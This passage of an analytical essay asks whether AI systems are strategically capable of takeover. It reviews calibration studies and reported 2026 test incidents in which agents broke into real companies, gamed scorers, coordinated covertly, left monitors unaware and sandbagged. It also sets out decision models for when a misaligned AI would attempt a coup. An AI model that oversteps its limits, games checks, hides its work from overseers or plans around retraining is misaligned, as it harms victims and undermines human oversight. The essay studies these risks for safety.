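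Strategic skill therefore seems to rise with technical skill, but less dependably. This gives the optimist some support, since it suggests that training on code and mathematics doesn't automatically make a model good at running a shop, let alone at conspiring. But only weeks after Fable 5's poor result, Opus 5 earned nearly twice as much. GPT-5.6 Sol, also a leading technical model, won the Arena.

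Developers could probably speed this up by training models on simulated businesses, where every run ends with a score, but it is less clear how much of that skill would carry over to dealing with people. In 2025, models were beating the human baseline in the simulated shop while Claudius was losing money in the real one. Andon Labs drew on its experience with real shops to design the second version of the simulation, which includes suppliers who cheat, and Opus 4.8 was still sending them money in May 2026.

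## Experiments: whether AI systems know their own limits

A misaligned AI that planned badly might wait for a safer opportunity if it knew how often its plans failed, and would be more likely to act early and fail if it didn't. Researchers have tested AI systems' knowledge of their own abilities mostly on programming and mathematics, where a system's judgment of itself can be checked.

### Calibration and discrimination

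*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell tasks one will probably complete from tasks one will probably fail.

Suppose an AI gives itself a 90% chance on each of five tasks and a 70% chance on each of five others, then completes three of the first five and one of the second five. Its estimates imply eight successes and it got four, so its calibration is bad. But it did better on the tasks it gave higher odds, so it has some discrimination. Another AI that gives itself a 40% chance on all ten tasks and completes four is right on average, but its estimates don't help it choose between tasks.

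Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The first AI scores about 0.71, and the second scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

An AI can correct overconfidence with simple arithmetic. The first AI, for example, would be right on average if it halved all its estimates. Poor discrimination has no such simple fix, so it is a better reason than overconfidence to hope that misaligned AIs will misjudge their chances.

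### Contracts with a penalty for failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Anthropic's more capable models were less overconfident than its weaker ones, but OpenAI's and Meta's models showed no such trend.

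In a second experiment, the models acted as contractors. Each was offered nine programming jobs in a row and could decline any. A correct program earned a simulated $1 and a faulty one cost $1. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Accepting every job therefore earned nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly what it could do would have made 50 cents per offer. The models found out whether each job had succeeded, and the researchers warned them in the instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

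Some models learned from this. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made roughly nothing. The models that improved earned more mainly because they took fewer jobs, and they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. Every model's average estimate stayed above 50%.

The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates. Each model mostly accepted jobs when its confidence was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. They were a little cautious, and turned down some jobs they expected to be slightly profitable. The inflated estimates caused the bad decisions. If a model has a 40% chance of success but estimates 65%, it expects to make 30 cents on the job but loses 20 cents on average.

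The stakes in that experiment never changed, so it couldn't show whether models demand better odds when failure costs more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with exam questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one cost λ points, and declining to answer earned zero. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least

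λ / (1 + λ)

which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. The models went on answering almost everything at every penalty, even when their own stated confidence was far too low. On one very hard exam, Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have lost only about a third as many points if it had followed its stated confidence. It would still have lost points, because that confidence was too high as well.

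So the rationality Barkan and colleagues found may hold only when the stakes are small and even. The penalties were just numbers in a prompt, and newer models may respond to them better. But a failed coup is much more like the 100-point penalty than the $1 one, and an AI with this fault would attempt a coup despite knowing the odds were too poor.

### Estimates during and after the work

In Barkan and colleagues' third experiment, ten models tried to fix faults in existing software and estimated their chance of success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found overconfidence, suggests that an agent already committed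 to an action has an incentive to justify it.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder software tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One copy of a model wrote a solution, and a second copy then reviewed it and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Actual success rate | Reviewer's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
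| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Gemini was even more confident before it began the work, with estimates averaging 99%. For all three models, these early estimates distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the reviews did, though the differences could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible solution draws the reviewer's attention away from how hard the task is. A plan for taking power might look just as plausible to the AI that wrote it.

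When a second copy instead judged unfinished work, its confidence usually fell as the work progressed. Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, well below the true rate. But the estimate fell slightly more in attempts that later succeeded. An AI that acted on doubts like these would abandon good plans as well as bad ones. The results may differ from those for Barkan's Claude models because here a separate copy made the estimates, with instructions to consider signs of confusion.

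Kaddour and colleagues also told reviewers to look for faults instead of checking whether the solution was correct. This cut overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, but the estimates were still too high. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good solutions (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points), so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have worked as well. Gemini's fell by 5 points for good solutions and 18 for bad ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. Those two models probably became better at spotting failures, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

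Second opinions from other models were of little use. Before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. A scheming AI that asked other AIs to check its plan might therefore find that they make the same mistake it did.

### Harder tasks and newer models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) reports on three models that estimated their chances of success at a task before starting it. An agent carries out these tasks by typing commands to a computer, for example to configure a system or repair code. One of the models, GLM-5.2, is a frontier model, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device.

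| Model | Success, easier benchmark | Overestimate | Success, harder benchmark | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2's advantage is partly arithmetic, since a model that succeeds 73% of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 27 points. All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

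For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a leading model of summer 2026, to list 100 unsolved mathematics problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They later excluded 13, mostly because somebody had already solved them or the question was unclear. The model's estimates for the other 87 averaged 62%. If those estimates had been accurate, it would have solved about 54 of the problems, but it solved nine.

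Its discrimination score of 0.71 was better than its calibration. It solved 3 of the 61 problems it had rated below 70%, 3 of the 17 it had rated in the seventies, and 3 of the 8 it had rated in the eighties. It failed the only problem it had rated at 90%.

The model picked these problems because it was confident about them, so the list over-represents problems where it had overestimated its chances, much as those who start wars tend to be those who overestimate their chances of winning. Its estimates for other problems may have been less inflated. But an AI choosing among possible plots would also pick the ones it was confident about.

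Overconfidence did little harm here, because the model could fail 78 times and still produce nine new results. An AI that would be caught after one failed plot would need to judge its options well enough to pick one that works the first time, and this model's top choice failed. The experiment also shows that plentiful feedback on a skill doesn't automatically teach a system how good it is at that skill, because the model was overconfident in mathematics, where AI systems get some of their clearest feedback.

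Not every model overrates itself. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild computer programs from scratch and then score their own work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points, but its accuracy was 96.8%, so it had little room to overrate itself. On one program, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70%, but their true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

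More reasoning doesn't reliably make AI systems better at judging their own performance. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models, and models that reasoned more, were generally better calibrated when answering questions. But in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), extra reasoning had almost no effect on how much agents overestimated their scores on long, specialised tasks. Giving the agents better information did improve their estimates.

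### Training an AI to know its limits

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't make it well calibrated, according to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), so developers have to train for calibration separately. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small model on simulated tasks. At every step the model stated its confidence, c, that the attempt would eventually succeed. Once the attempt was over, the training program added a reward for each step of

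1 − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the Brier score turned upside down, so a model earns most by stating its true chance. In one set of tasks, the average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 points to under 12, and the model got no worse at the tasks themselves. The training took 120 rounds of 24 attempts, or 2,880 in all.

The model learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. An AI with this kind of self-knowledge might realise that it was bad at coups in general but have little idea whether a particular coup would work.

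Such training may also carry over poorly to unfamiliar problems. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that lowered a model's overall confidence and cut its calibration error from 47 points to 25 on problems unlike those in training. But the model's confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and its discrimination score on the same problems fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

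Developers have good commercial reasons to improve calibration anyway, since customers want to know when they can trust an AI's work. An AI might also correct for its own overconfidence. In an earlier essay, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, Barkan and colleagues write that future models will probably be trained on research about AI overconfidence. They also calculated what a correction would be worth in the contract work. GPT-4.1 trusted its own estimates, accepted every job and made nothing. With the best possible threshold for accepting jobs, it would have made about 10 cents per job, a fifth of what it would have made with perfect self-knowledge.

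### From programming tasks to a coup

Most of these tasks take minutes or hours, and somebody can check the result. None of the studies measures an AI's estimate of its chance of success at a one-shot political or military act.

There is some reason to expect AI systems to be overconfident about coups too, since their overconfidence grew as the tasks got harder. An AI with no track record of coups would not know how far to correct for this, and the right correction can't be read off the experiments, where it varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra would have had to divide its estimates by six in mathematics, Gemini 3 Pro by three and a half when reviewing software, and GLM-5.2 by only about 1.2 on the easier command-line tasks.

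On the other hand, an AI could treat whether its own plot would succeed as an ordinary forecasting question, and the best systems already forecast world events about as well as excellent human forecasters. It could start from the fact that about half of open coup attempts succeed. But officers with troops made those attempts, so the AI would have to judge how much worse its own position was.

People might also misread an AI's confidence. A model may tell customers it will succeed because training rewarded it for sounding capable, while acting on a lower private estimate. Barkan's contracts are evidence against this, because the models accepted jobs in line with their stated estimates, including many they then failed. A misaligned AI could still lie about its chances if asked.

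Even an accurate estimate of its chances of success helps an AI only if it makes the estimate before acting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or question the other, for instance because the evidence conflicts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. How well a model completed tasks had little to do with how well it recognized when to hold back. Some agents cancelled a flight before discovering that they couldn't book a replacement. Those requests were flawed rather than too difficult, but an AI that acts before checking would be especially likely to fail at something it can't undo.

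A human plotter might be no better at judging their own limits. Barkan and colleagues did not test people, but they cite an experiment by Cash and others in which models distinguished their successes from their failures about as well as humans did, or better, on trivia and on interpreting drawings. Researchers could get closer to the takeover case by asking AI models before each war game how likely they are to win, much as Johnson and colleagues asked their volunteers to predict their rank, though the models would still know that they could lose and play again.

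## Observation: what misbehaving AI agents have done

In 2026, AI agents from four developers broke into real companies' computer systems during tests. Nobody planned the break-ins, so they show how agents act in situations their developers didn't expect, where mistakes have real victims. If the optimistic argument is right, we should find that the agents combined technical skill with poor judgement. If the sufficiency reply is right, poor judgement should not have stopped them from breaking in.

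### Four break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases, all from *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The instructions also set no limits on where to look.

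Claude Mythos 5 had to hack a made-up company. It decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, a real public software library, hoping the company would install it. It spent most of the session trying to open an account there, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems ran the software, probably all belonging to security firms that check new uploads. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that firm's database. PyPI removed the software within an hour. The model's written reasoning mostly described the internet it was using as a simulation.

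Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In four separate runs, it failed to do so, then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company instead. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the organisers had included it in the exercise. It copied user records and deleted an account.

The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine on schedule. The model then considered at length whether the internet it could reach was real, concluded that it was inside a complete replica, and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognized the company's name.

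An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide any of this, yet took months to notice it. The company began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The two victims they had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents. Staff missed the Opus 4.6 case, which happened in January and became known in August.

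A fifth incident did not depend on a configuration mistake. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Poor judgement or convenient judgement

In July, Anthropic thought the models had made an arguably reasonable mistake, but by September it had changed its mind. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the break-in, one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the break-in, the model had clearly identified only 1% of it as real. This exaggerates the difference, because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model often didn't discuss the question. But the research model showed the same pattern while actively investigating whether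 the internet was real. It classified 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, compared with 66% for a fresh copy.

So the models could judge their situation fairly well, but did worse when the right answer would have meant giving up the task. Better information helped only somewhat. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replies admitting that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. It dropped the original plan every time only when it was told unmistakably that the target was on the public internet.

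This weakness differs from the one in the optimistic argument, which comes from a lack of feedback. It may be easier to fix, since an AI could ask a fresh copy of itself to look at the evidence. But an AI attached to a plan for taking power would have the same reason to explain away bad news, and it might also have trouble stopping. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next move, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

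Anthropic had also been reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it discussed in July, stopped by itself. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so it may have stopped originally through luck rather than good judgement.

### Twelve hundred agents and one wrong belief

The OpenAI incident was much larger. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

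AI agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store, and reached the internet through it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

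Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not check this. The agents spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. None of this improved their scores.

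Their mistake fits the optimistic argument closely. When agents attacked a server, they usually found out quickly whether the attempt had worked. But each agent's run ended once it submitted its one final answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether it had passed. The agents were highly skilled where feedback was fast, but wrong about the one-shot decision. Some tried to get the missing feedback by setting up programs that would send back information about the scorer after their own runs had ended. One of these programs revealed part of the command that started the scorer. A person who had read the same paper might well have made the same mistake.

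Many agents were eager to fool the scorer. About 7% of the records METR examined contained faked entries, which all appeared to be small trials. The agents rarely tried to fool people, although one described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary diagnostics. METR found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. One team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI's technical report says that on 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents crashed the software store on 4 July. Security staff took the store offline and closed the gaps they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July.

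The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers, copied four private collections of code and took some internal data. They later gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July. By then, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

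### How well the agents worked together

Karnofsky's argument from numbers depends on AIs cooperating, but the models in the vending-machine contests kept betraying one another. The ExploitGym agents did cooperate. They divided up the work, put particular agents in charge of projects and let one another veto plans. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the group.

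OpenAI believes the forbidden communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together, and found that it became more common during a training run. This is evidence against the optimist's fourth premise, that nothing else supplies the missing strategic skill, because the agents seem to have transferred a skill from permitted teamwork to forbidden teamwork. Complex cheating, which the training rewarded, also became more common during training. Christiano had warned about this kind of problem.

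The agents also coordinated badly at times. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and then went ahead. Another had doubts about running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's servers, but treated a "GO" from a fellow agent as permission. Several guessed when their machines would next restart, based on very little evidence, and were wrong. Even 1,200 agents did not correct the mistaken belief about the scorer, because they had learned it from the same paper and from one another.

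### Entry, damage and success

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported the Google case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026). With four developers affected, the problem is unlikely to come from one company's training methods or one badly configured test.

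As predicted, the agents often misjudged their situation but still broke into computer systems. Breaking in is the kind of task that AI systems can learn from quick feedback, and it didn't always take much skill. The three Claude models in Anthropic's July report used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, while OpenAI's agents discovered previously unknown flaws.

Poor judgement limited what the agents achieved much more than it limited the damage they did. The attack on Hugging Face was useless to them, and Anthropic reports no case in which breaking into a real system produced the flag, but the victims still suffered the damage. An AI can therefore cause serious harm with a plan that fails, which supports the sufficiency reply about damage. Takeover is different because the AI has to gain power and keep it, and these agents showed little sign that they could use their access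 to get what they wanted.

These agents weren't trying to gain power. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at a task people gave it. Cheating on this scale still counts as misaligned, since OpenAI did not want it, but an AI with ambitions of its own might choose its targets more carefully. The longest of these episodes lasted weeks, and most individual runs were far shorter, so they are weak evidence about plans that take years.

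### Doing worse work without saying so

An AI could also do harm by doing worse work without saying so. For example, a model might complete 16% of the items in a set of coding tasks when its developer presents the work as research to make AI more capable, but only 10% when similar work is presented as safety research.

This would take hardly any strategic skill. The model would need no accomplices and no plan spanning several tasks. A single failure would look ordinary, because in this example the model also fails 84% of the items in the other condition. By the formula for comparing two success rates, the developer would need about 490 independent items of each kind to detect the difference reliably. If AIs did much of the research on controlling later AIs, an undetected loss of this size could weaken the defenders without any AI having planned it.

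A misaligned AI that quietly did poor work on safety research could do harm without good long-range planning, because the harm could build up from thousands of separate short tasks. AI's weakness at such planning is therefore less reassuring. Poor work alone would not amount to a takeover strategy, though, because slower safety research helps a misaligned AI only if something else gives it power.

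### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

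Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and later added monitors that can halt a run. It also gave METR wide access for an independent investigation. It is expanding training that includes some impossible tasks and rewards the model for accepting failure on them. Anthropic had left early versions of this training out of the final Mythos 5, partly because staff preferred the model without it and Anthropic suspected that it made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake.

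In a simulated version of the flawed exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so less often, but still in 31% and 33% of runs. They took such actions only when they said, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

The new training gives the model feedback on when to give up, which the optimist expected AI to learn slowly. This is good if it also makes the model care about the limits people set. A model that kept its bad aims and only got better at recognizing a hopeless plan would be more dangerous than Mythos 5.

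Governments have moved more slowly. FBC News quoted Greg Casar, a Texas congressman, who found the OpenAI incident alarming. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

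Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers tests like these. If they are right, the Commission would have the least authority over testing, where most of the known break-ins happened.

### Incidents nobody has found

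Nearly all of these few cases come from tests with the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after it failed during ordinary use in ways that earlier tests had not captured.

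Most of the evidence also comes from the developers, who have reasons to present it favourably. METR's investigation was independent, but OpenAI set the period it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that its AI assistants had misled it.

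Monitors can also be misled. An Anthropic monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to classify the actions as causing no real harm. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with access to the model's reasoning and about 50% without it. Mythos 5 apparently wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

Some OpenAI models escaped their test environments and then announced that they had finished the task. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that they apparently weren't strategic enough to keep quiet, but that people might never hear about models that escaped for other reasons. One of METR's investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

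Suppose that in 80 of every 100 incidents the AI is careless, and in the other 20 it hides its actions well. If developers discover three-quarters of the careless cases and one in twenty of the well-hidden ones, they will know of 60 careless cases and one well-hidden case. Judging from these, they would conclude that fewer than 2% of misbehaving AIs are good at concealment, when the true figure is 20%.

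Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other break-in as serious as the four it already knew about. This is some evidence against a large hidden group. But the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would have missed an AI that stayed offline and quietly did bad work.

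## Decision models: what an AI that doubts its own plans might do

Suppose a misaligned AI knows that its strategic judgement is unreliable, perhaps because it has read the research on AI overconfidence. It could still attempt a takeover, or it could wait until it is more capable, make a deal with humans, build up influence legally, leave matters to a later AI, or try to slow AI development. Decision models help work out which option would suit it best. They assume that the AI weighs possible gains against possible losses fairly consistently. Real systems may not do this, as the exam experiments with penalties for wrong answers showed.

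### When an attempt is worth making

Joseph Carlsmith set out the best-known model of this choice in July 2024, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. In his model, an AI faces the choice only if it makes plans and sticks to them, thinks of takeover as an option, and cares about some result far enough in the future for a takeover to help with it. An AI that only wants to fetch a coffee within five minutes doesn't meet the last condition, because a takeover wouldn't help it get the coffee in time.

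The choice facing an AI that meets these conditions depends on its chance of success, how much it values success, how much it minds failure, how good its best alternative is, and how unwilling it is to use the means, such as lying or killing. Carlsmith calls this unwillingness *inhibition*.

In a later version of the framework, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has about a 50% chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. If she rates that life at 60 points, her present life at 50 and getting caught at 0, the attempt is worth only 30 points on average, so she should keep her job. She would need at least an 83% chance of success (50/60) to make it worthwhile. If she dislikes lying and stealing enough to take 5 points off the value of success, she would need 91%.

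The same comparison is simpler on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure 0. If *a* is the value of not trying and *p* is the chance of success, the AI should try only if

p > a

For the employee, *a* is 0.83. It would be close to 1 for an AI that is content with its work and dreads deletion, and close to 0 for an AI with nothing to lose.

Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom mostly skip this comparison in their classic arguments for AI risk. They assume an AI so powerful that it could take over easily and in many ways. Such an AI hardly needs to consider failure, and can look for a route that avoids anything it is unwilling to do. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has. Carlsmith replies that takeover would look much less appealing if the attempt carried even a 1% chance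 of losing the paperclip.

Poor strategic skill could therefore protect humans in two ways. It lowers the AI's chance of success, and it leaves the AI with fewer routes to power, which makes it more likely that every remaining route involves something the AI is unwilling to do.

### Acting now or later

An AI that doesn't try today may be able to try later. Let *q* be the chance that a later attempt would succeed, and *s* the chance that the AI still has its aims and its position by then. Waiting is worth s × q, so the AI should act now only if *p* is greater than both *a* and s × q.

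Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of success if it acts now and would have a 50% chance later. If it has a 30% chance of keeping its aims and position until then, waiting gives it a 15% chance of success overall, so it waits. If it has only a 15% chance of keeping them, waiting gives it a 7.5% chance, so it acts now unless its peaceful alternatives are worth more to it than a 10% chance of success.

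An AI could lose its position because its developer releases a better model, or because the company's board dismisses the chief executive who supported the project. It could lose its aims through retraining. How likely this is depends on how training affects an AI that behaves well only to hide what it wants. Such an AI gets good scores whatever its real aims are, so training neither pushes those aims in a new direction nor holds them in place, and they might change as a side effect of other adjustments. The AI could try to steer its own training, but this seems extremely difficult, and it may have a realistic chance of takeover before it can do that.

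Small changes in an AI's aims could also add up. The AI might accept one slight change in return for greater ability, and the changed AI might then accept another. After enough of these changes, it would no longer want what the original AI wanted.

The table shows how the AI's best waiting time depends on these risks. In this example, the AI's chance of success starts at 10% and rises by 5 percentage points a month, and its chance of losing its aims or position is either 10% or 30% each month.

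| Months waited | Chance of success if it tries | Overall chance, 10% monthly loss | Overall chance, 30% monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| 4 | 30% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| 8 | 50% | 21.5% | 2.9% |
| 12 | 70% | 19.8% | 1.0% |

With the lower risk, the AI does best to wait seven or eight months. With the higher risk, it does best to act after one month, when its chance of success is only 15%. In both cases, it does better to act before success is nearly certain.

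Frequent retraining and replacement would therefore make misaligned AIs attempt takeovers earlier, but it would also lower their overall chance of success, even though they always pick the option with the best chance. In the table, the higher monthly loss cuts the AI's best overall chance from 21.5% to 10.5%. This counts only one AI, though, and its replacement may be misaligned too.

An AI that was barely capable of takeover might misjudge the timing and either act too early or miss its best opportunity. It could predict the world well and still judge poorly what a future version of itself would want, because its training probably never scored it on that.

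### Correcting for overconfidence

Carlsmith assumes the AI's estimate of its chances is reasonably accurate. But AI systems have mostly overrated themselves in tests. An AI that knew this should consider how often plans like its own succeed and how well it can tell good plans from bad ones.

Suppose an AI first estimates that a takeover plan has a 40% chance of working, but it believes that only 5 in every 100 such plans would work. It also knows that it gives an estimate of about 40% to three-fifths of the plans that would work and to one-fifth of those that would fail. Out of 100 plans, that is 3 of the 5 that would work and 19 of the 95 that would fail, so a plan it rates at 40% has a 3 in 22 chance of working, or about 14%. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and not trying 0.2, the correction changes its decision from trying to not trying.

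The right correction depends on how well the AI distinguishes good plans from bad ones. If it gave the 40% estimate to only one in twenty bad plans, the corrected figure would be 39%, and it could trust its original estimate. If it gave that estimate to good and bad plans equally often, it should lower its estimate to 5%.

The result depends even more on the starting rate, which nobody knows. An AI that started from the success rate of open coup attempts, about 50%, would get 75% from the same calculation. Self-doubt would then make it *more* willing to try. An AI that wanted a reason to go ahead might choose that rate even if its own position was much weaker.

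Uncertainty differs from overconfidence, and it need not lower the AI's estimate of its chance of success. If the AI thinks its chance is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, its overall estimate is 20%, the same as if it were sure of 20%. But uncertainty can give it a reason to learn more before acting. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0, and not trying 0.2. The AI then gains nothing on average by trying now. If it first learns which figure is right, it can try only when the chance is 35%, which raises the average value to 0.275. However, some ways of finding out, such as asking officers whether they would join a coup, could expose the plan.

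Self-doubt also affects timing less than one might expect. An AI that overrates its present chances probably overrates its future chances too. If it corrects for this by halving both *p* and *q*, waiting is still better than acting now in exactly the same cases. But both options look worse compared with *a*, so doubt mainly pushes the AI towards options that never involve a takeover attempt.

### Lawful influence

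Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's framework, thought that these peaceful options would often be attractive even to an AI with very strange aims. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, could argue for the right to own its labour, then sell its services and buy a vast number of them. A violent takeover would take a lot of resources, and the AI could lose everything if it failed. Other AIs, including misaligned ones with different aims, would also have reasons to resist. Barnett added that even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile, because the AI might gain little that it couldn't get through trade.

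Another commenter expected the peaceful alternatives to be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because it would want hardly anything that humans want and humans could not reliably promise it a share of the future. This disagreement is about the size of *a*, which probably depends on how ambitious the AI is. It would be larger for an AI that wants something it can buy, such as a warehouse full of paperclips, than for one that wants to turn whole galaxies into paperclips.

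Business also suits a weak strategist better than conspiracy does, because it provides frequent feedback and a bad investment doesn't usually get an AI deleted. An AI that knew it was bad at long plans could get rich through many short ones. But it might then use its wealth to take over without violence. One critic of Barnett's comment imagined AIs bribing politicians to legalise the heat pollution from robot factories, which then boil the oceans. Barnett considered that both violent and unlawful, but the critic was arguing that lobbying could achieve the same result legally.

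The peaceful route also has to remain more attractive than crime. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned AI that wants zinc, which humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. Humans can punish a theft, but doing so also hurts them, so they will do it only if letting the theft go would hurt them more. If they would punish a theft, the AI buys the zinc even though it cares nothing for human welfare; otherwise it steals. The threat would weaken as people came to depend on AI, because switching it off would hurt them more.

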